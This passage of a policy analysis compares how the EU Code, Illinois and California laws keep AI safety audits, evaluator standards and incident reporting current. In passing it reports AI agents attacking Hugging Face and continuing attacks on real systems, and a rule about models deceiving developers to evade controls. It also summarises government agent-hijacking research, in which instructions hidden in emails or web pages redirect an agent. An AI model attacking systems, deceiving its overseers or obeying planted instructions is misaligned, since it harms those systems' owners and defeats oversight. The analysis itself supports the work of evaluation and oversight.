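| How requirements change | Developers reassess their frameworks at least yearly | Developers review their frameworks yearly; the state recommends amendments | The agency regularly reviews its criteria | The agency can adopt further professional standards |

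### "State of the art" in the EU Code

Under the Code, a developer writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and it must keep this framework "state-of-the-art". The Code also recognises new methods that achieve the same or better safety more efficiently. A developer can therefore replace an old test without waiting for officials to amend a list.

The developer must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, such as a safeguard becoming less effective or a planned major change in how it develops models. A serious incident or near miss can also be a reason, even if it involved another company's model, as long as that model was similar and the incident suggests an unacceptable risk. This could spread lessons between competitors. For example, after OpenAI's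 agents attacked Hugging Face, other companies with similar agents might have had to review their frameworks.

Each reassessment has to cover whether the developer has followed its framework so far and how it expects to build and use models over the next 12 months. The developer explains every framework update in a changelog and gives the EU's AI Office unredacted access within five business days. Officials can then ask why the developer has dropped a test or loosened a threshold.

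The Code also calls for outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they should have access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But a developer doesn't need one if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, so the second exemption could apply often. A developer might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little time or access, so the AI Office would have to judge whether its efforts were reasonable.

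An early draft was stricter. It called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and the passage that The Decoder quoted contained neither exemption. The Decoder noted that the AI Act did not provide for such external audits, which may have weakened the case for an absolute requirement.

Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act, so the AI Office can still object to a signatory's methods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls. The effect of the phrase "state of the art" will depend on whether officials use those powers when a developer relies on an outdated test.

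### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois will require a yearly audit of any developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules require a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework.

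Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that evaluators should use their own tools to test models, instead of confirming that developers do what they claim. Fathom has an interest in this argument because it promotes independent verification organizations, but the distinction is important. The Illinois auditor may well find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but has no duty to check whether the test was any good.

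The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can, however, require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must explain any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but an auditor that hopes to return the following year still has reason to be lenient. The Act requires neither the random assignment nor the repeat checks that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. It forbids an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other, but does not make clear whether an ordinary business deal counts, so Accenture's agreement to promote Anthropic's tools might be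 acceptable. California's AB 1405 handles such cases better because it also covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

The developer can redact trade secrets and details that affect security before the report goes to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to read the full version. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them. If officials see only redacted reports, they may have the same problem as readers of METR's November study of Anthropic, who could see the conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it.

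The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit. The embarrassment of publishing a bad report probably deters much larger companies more than the fines do.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply but will become outdated, as a named test would. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, when the audits begin. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The companies with the most capable models would probably still exceed it, because they also keep increasing the computing power they use.

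Illinois has two ways to keep the Act current. From January 1, 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report each year on developments in the field and recommend any amendments. The first report will have little audit evidence, since developers may have only just received their audits. The agency can also accept compliance with a federal law in place of the state's requirements if that law is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. This would let Illinois adopt a better federal system without rewriting its own.

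### Designation and registration in California

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide what applicants must show to become independent verification organizations. Applicants will have to describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must revise its criteria as technology and good practice change, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know which tests are out of date, but they have an interest in tests their employers can pass.

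An earlier version of the bill would have created a new state commission for this work, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. The final law relies on an existing agency instead and does not require developers to hire a designated organisation. A developer may still want to hire one, because a court can consider an audit under the state's standards if someone sues over harm from the developer's system, although the audit would not settle the case.

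BSA, a software industry association, objected that California might favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field was ready. The history of SWE-bench makes this a reasonable worry. However, the law lets each applicant propose its own methods and requires the agency to keep its criteria under review, so the state has not committed to any one test. The agency could require applicants to pass a planted-fault trial, and to requalify on new systems, without new legislation.

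AB 1405 has less to do with the quality of an auditor's methods. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to carry out the audits that companies need to comply with California law. Each auditor must list the standards it applies and describe the basis for any claims about its accuracy. An earlier draft also required documents to substantiate those claims and enough detail for an outsider to assess the auditor's procedures. Those requirements were dropped, so an auditor can register without proving that it finds faults.

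Legislators also relaxed a restriction on auditors taking jobs with clients. The earlier draft barred an auditor from accepting employment with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It is stricter in one respect, since it forbids auditors from evaluating systems they helped to build.

Audit reports under AB 1405 must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. This requirement is valuable because it gives every covered audit a protection that evaluators such as Apollo Research have had to negotiate for themselves. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it.

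The California Chamber of Commerce called the register premature. Its representative told legislators that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, Citizen Portal reports. A supporter of the bill told the same panel that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts provide. The Chamber has the stronger argument about the register as it stands, since people may mistake registration for a sign of quality despite the state's disclaimer. But AB 1405 allows the agency to add standards of competence, and the working groups under SB 813 could supply them.

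The register could also be expensive for small evaluators. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. If fees covered all of this, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 if 1,000 did. The law covers audits of many kinds of AI system, so California may get enough registrations to keep fees low, but a high fee would exclude some of the specialists most useful for testing advanced models.

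### Which incidents a developer must report

Illinois requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many events that evaluators would want to know about.

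The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified had this law applied. It caused no known injury and fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. It could still have qualified under a rule about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that rule applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed each of those conditions. Anthropic's incidents would have been even less likely to qualify, since two of its models continued their attacks on real systems without needing to deceive anyone at Anthropic.

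A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. An official can use this to decide whether to investigate, but it is too brief for an evaluator to recreate the failure, as are the summaries in incident databases. The developer may amend its report as it learns more but doesn't have to. A better rule would require the developer to file a second, confidential report once it had found the cause, with enough detail for a government institute to write a test.

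The state can already pass reports to the federal government, so the reports could reach an institute with the skills to use them. The public will see only anonymous, aggregated information in the yearly report. Members of the public can also report incidents, which is useful because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

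The EU Code is broader in one respect, because a near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its framework. Under the Code, developers should also keep relevant records before anything serious happens, since the information may otherwise be scattered or lost. Better records might have helped OpenAI connect the message board its staff noticed in May with the overloaded server in July.

### From an institute's finding to new guidance

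Government institutes can change their advice without waiting for a legislature. The two best known are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Neither regulates AI companies, so developers can choose whether to act on their findings.

A developer may act quickly if the finding concerns a flaw in its product. In 2025, CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that an attacker who combined the flaws with hidden instructions to the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

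Improving widely used tests takes more work. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The institute used a public benchmark, AgentDojo, to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for new attacks that the institute developed with UK AISI's red team.

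The institute also repeated its attacks, since a real attacker can try more than once. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of working, the rate after 25 would have been close to 100%. The difference suggests that the agent reliably resisted some attacks and was vulnerable to others, which an average from single attempts would not show.

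Based on these findings, the institute advised evaluators to keep devising attacks for the particular model they were testing, to report results for each task separately and to measure success over several attempts. A law that fixed the original set of attacks would have let a developer report 11%, while one that referred to current guidance could have required the stronger test as soon as the institute revised its advice.

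Such advice can reach developers through the state laws, but slowly. Illinois requires each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards and industry best practices, and to review the framework every year. A developer might not consider new guidance until almost a year after it is published, and the auditor might not examine the resulting change until a year after that.

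### How long an assessment stays valid

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, its safeguards and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. They propose that each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

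For example, an auditor might find that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. That finding might hold only while the developer keeps the same filter at the same setting and nobody finds a reliable way around it. Giving the chatbot a new voice might not affect either condition, but loosening the filter would invalidate the finding, even if the audit were only a week old.

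The difference between a yearly audit and one that follows each important change can be large. Suppose a developer makes six important changes a year at random times. After an audit, the chance that no such change has happened t years later is e^(−6t). Averaged over a year, this is

(1 − e^(−6)) / 6

or about 17%, so a person who consulted the latest yearly audit at a random time would usually find it out of date. If an auditor instead reviewed each change within two weeks, the findings would be current about 79% of the time, because that is the chance that the previous two weeks contained no important change.

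A full audit every two months would be expensive, and some parts of a company change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. A small change to a filter might then need only an automatic rerun of the filter's tests.

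Illinois comes closer to a fixed yearly cycle. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified model, but it doesn't need another audit until the next annual one. If it releases a more capable model the day after an audit ends, almost a year may pass before an auditor examines how it handled that release. The EU Code responds better to changes because they can trigger a reassessment at any time. However, the developer usually knows about a change first and has to decide whether it is serious enough to require a reassessment. Requiring developers to notify their evaluators when a listed assumption fails would leave less to the developer's judgement.

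### Voluntary commitments and federal bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

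If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators plausibly meet the accord's terms, a company can comply without giving evaluators nearly as much access as an employee has. The accord may still help evaluators outside OpenAI, because a signatory that refused to appoint any auditor would have to explain its refusal publicly.

Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry, that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested medium-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic influence on the largest AI companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought an international system would be very hard to create before the United States had its own.

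One of the proposals Congress has considered for a national system is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would license independent verification organizations to oversee the most capable models. If an organization found that a model did not comply or posed an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

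Fathom compares this draft bill with proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. Anthropic, like the draft bill, would also have CAISI decide what counts as safe enough. OpenAI would have CAISI set only the methods for audits, so a developer could use an approved method without having to meet any particular level of safety.

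Obernolte also supports the Frontier Act, a separate bill that would put testing requirements into federal law. In September, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill, which had not become law as of early October.

States have begun to study or test these ideas. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state will set safety outcomes and independent experts will check whether products meet them. The pilot could provide useful evidence on outcome duties if the state also records which problems the experts miss.

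California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the most advanced developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. He also asked whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. A definition would address the Chamber of Commerce's main complaint, and requiring embedded evaluators would stop developers from withdrawing access after an unwelcome report.

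### Minimal compliance or a performance

O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries instead about companies that volunteer for tests to reassure the public but don't sincerely want to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

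Audits in Gujarat support O'Shaughnessy's warning, since many factories there bought compulsory audits that were too cheap to be thorough. But in Duflo and colleagues' experiment, audits improved under the new system even though they remained compulsory. Poor incentives therefore seem to have caused the poor audits more than the legal requirement did.

Under voluntary arrangements, AI evaluators have had very good access in some cases and rather limited access in others. Anthropic gave METR access comparable to that of its own risk staff, while OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. A law requiring access is most useful when developers would otherwise offer little or none. It could discourage more thorough evaluations if companies treated the legal minimum as sufficient, so it should set a minimum without implying that all passing audits are equally thorough.

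Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make the differences between audits visible. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A law could require level 1 now and raise the requirement later. If auditors stated the level in each report, a developer that did only the minimum could not easily present its audit as equal to a deeper one.

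### Inspecting the auditors

Someone also has to check that an auditor did the work its report describes. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

PCAOB inspectors examine the files from a selection of an accounting firm's audits. The board reported serious deficiencies in 29% of the audits reviewed in 2020, 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022. Such a deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, not necessarily that the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Accountants have had far longer than AI evaluators to develop their methods,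 yet inspectors still find frequent failures after two decades of supervision.

Foreign companies listed in the United States provide better evidence of whether inspections help, because some countries kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors whom the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious doubts about a client's survival and weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But it fits the results from Gujarat, where auditors reported more pollution when they knew that someone might repeat their readings.

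California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years, which would help inspectors check their work. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. But the law doesn't require routine inspections. A client with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain, so the agency may never look at that auditor's files.

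Inspecting an evaluator's files would reveal whether the evaluator skipped a test, used an obsolete set of attacks or drew a conclusion its evidence didn't support. Inspection would be less useful for finding faults that the evaluator's methods could not detect, because the files might look sound. A supervisor could cover both problems by inspecting a random sample of files each year and giving the same evaluators planted-fault trials.
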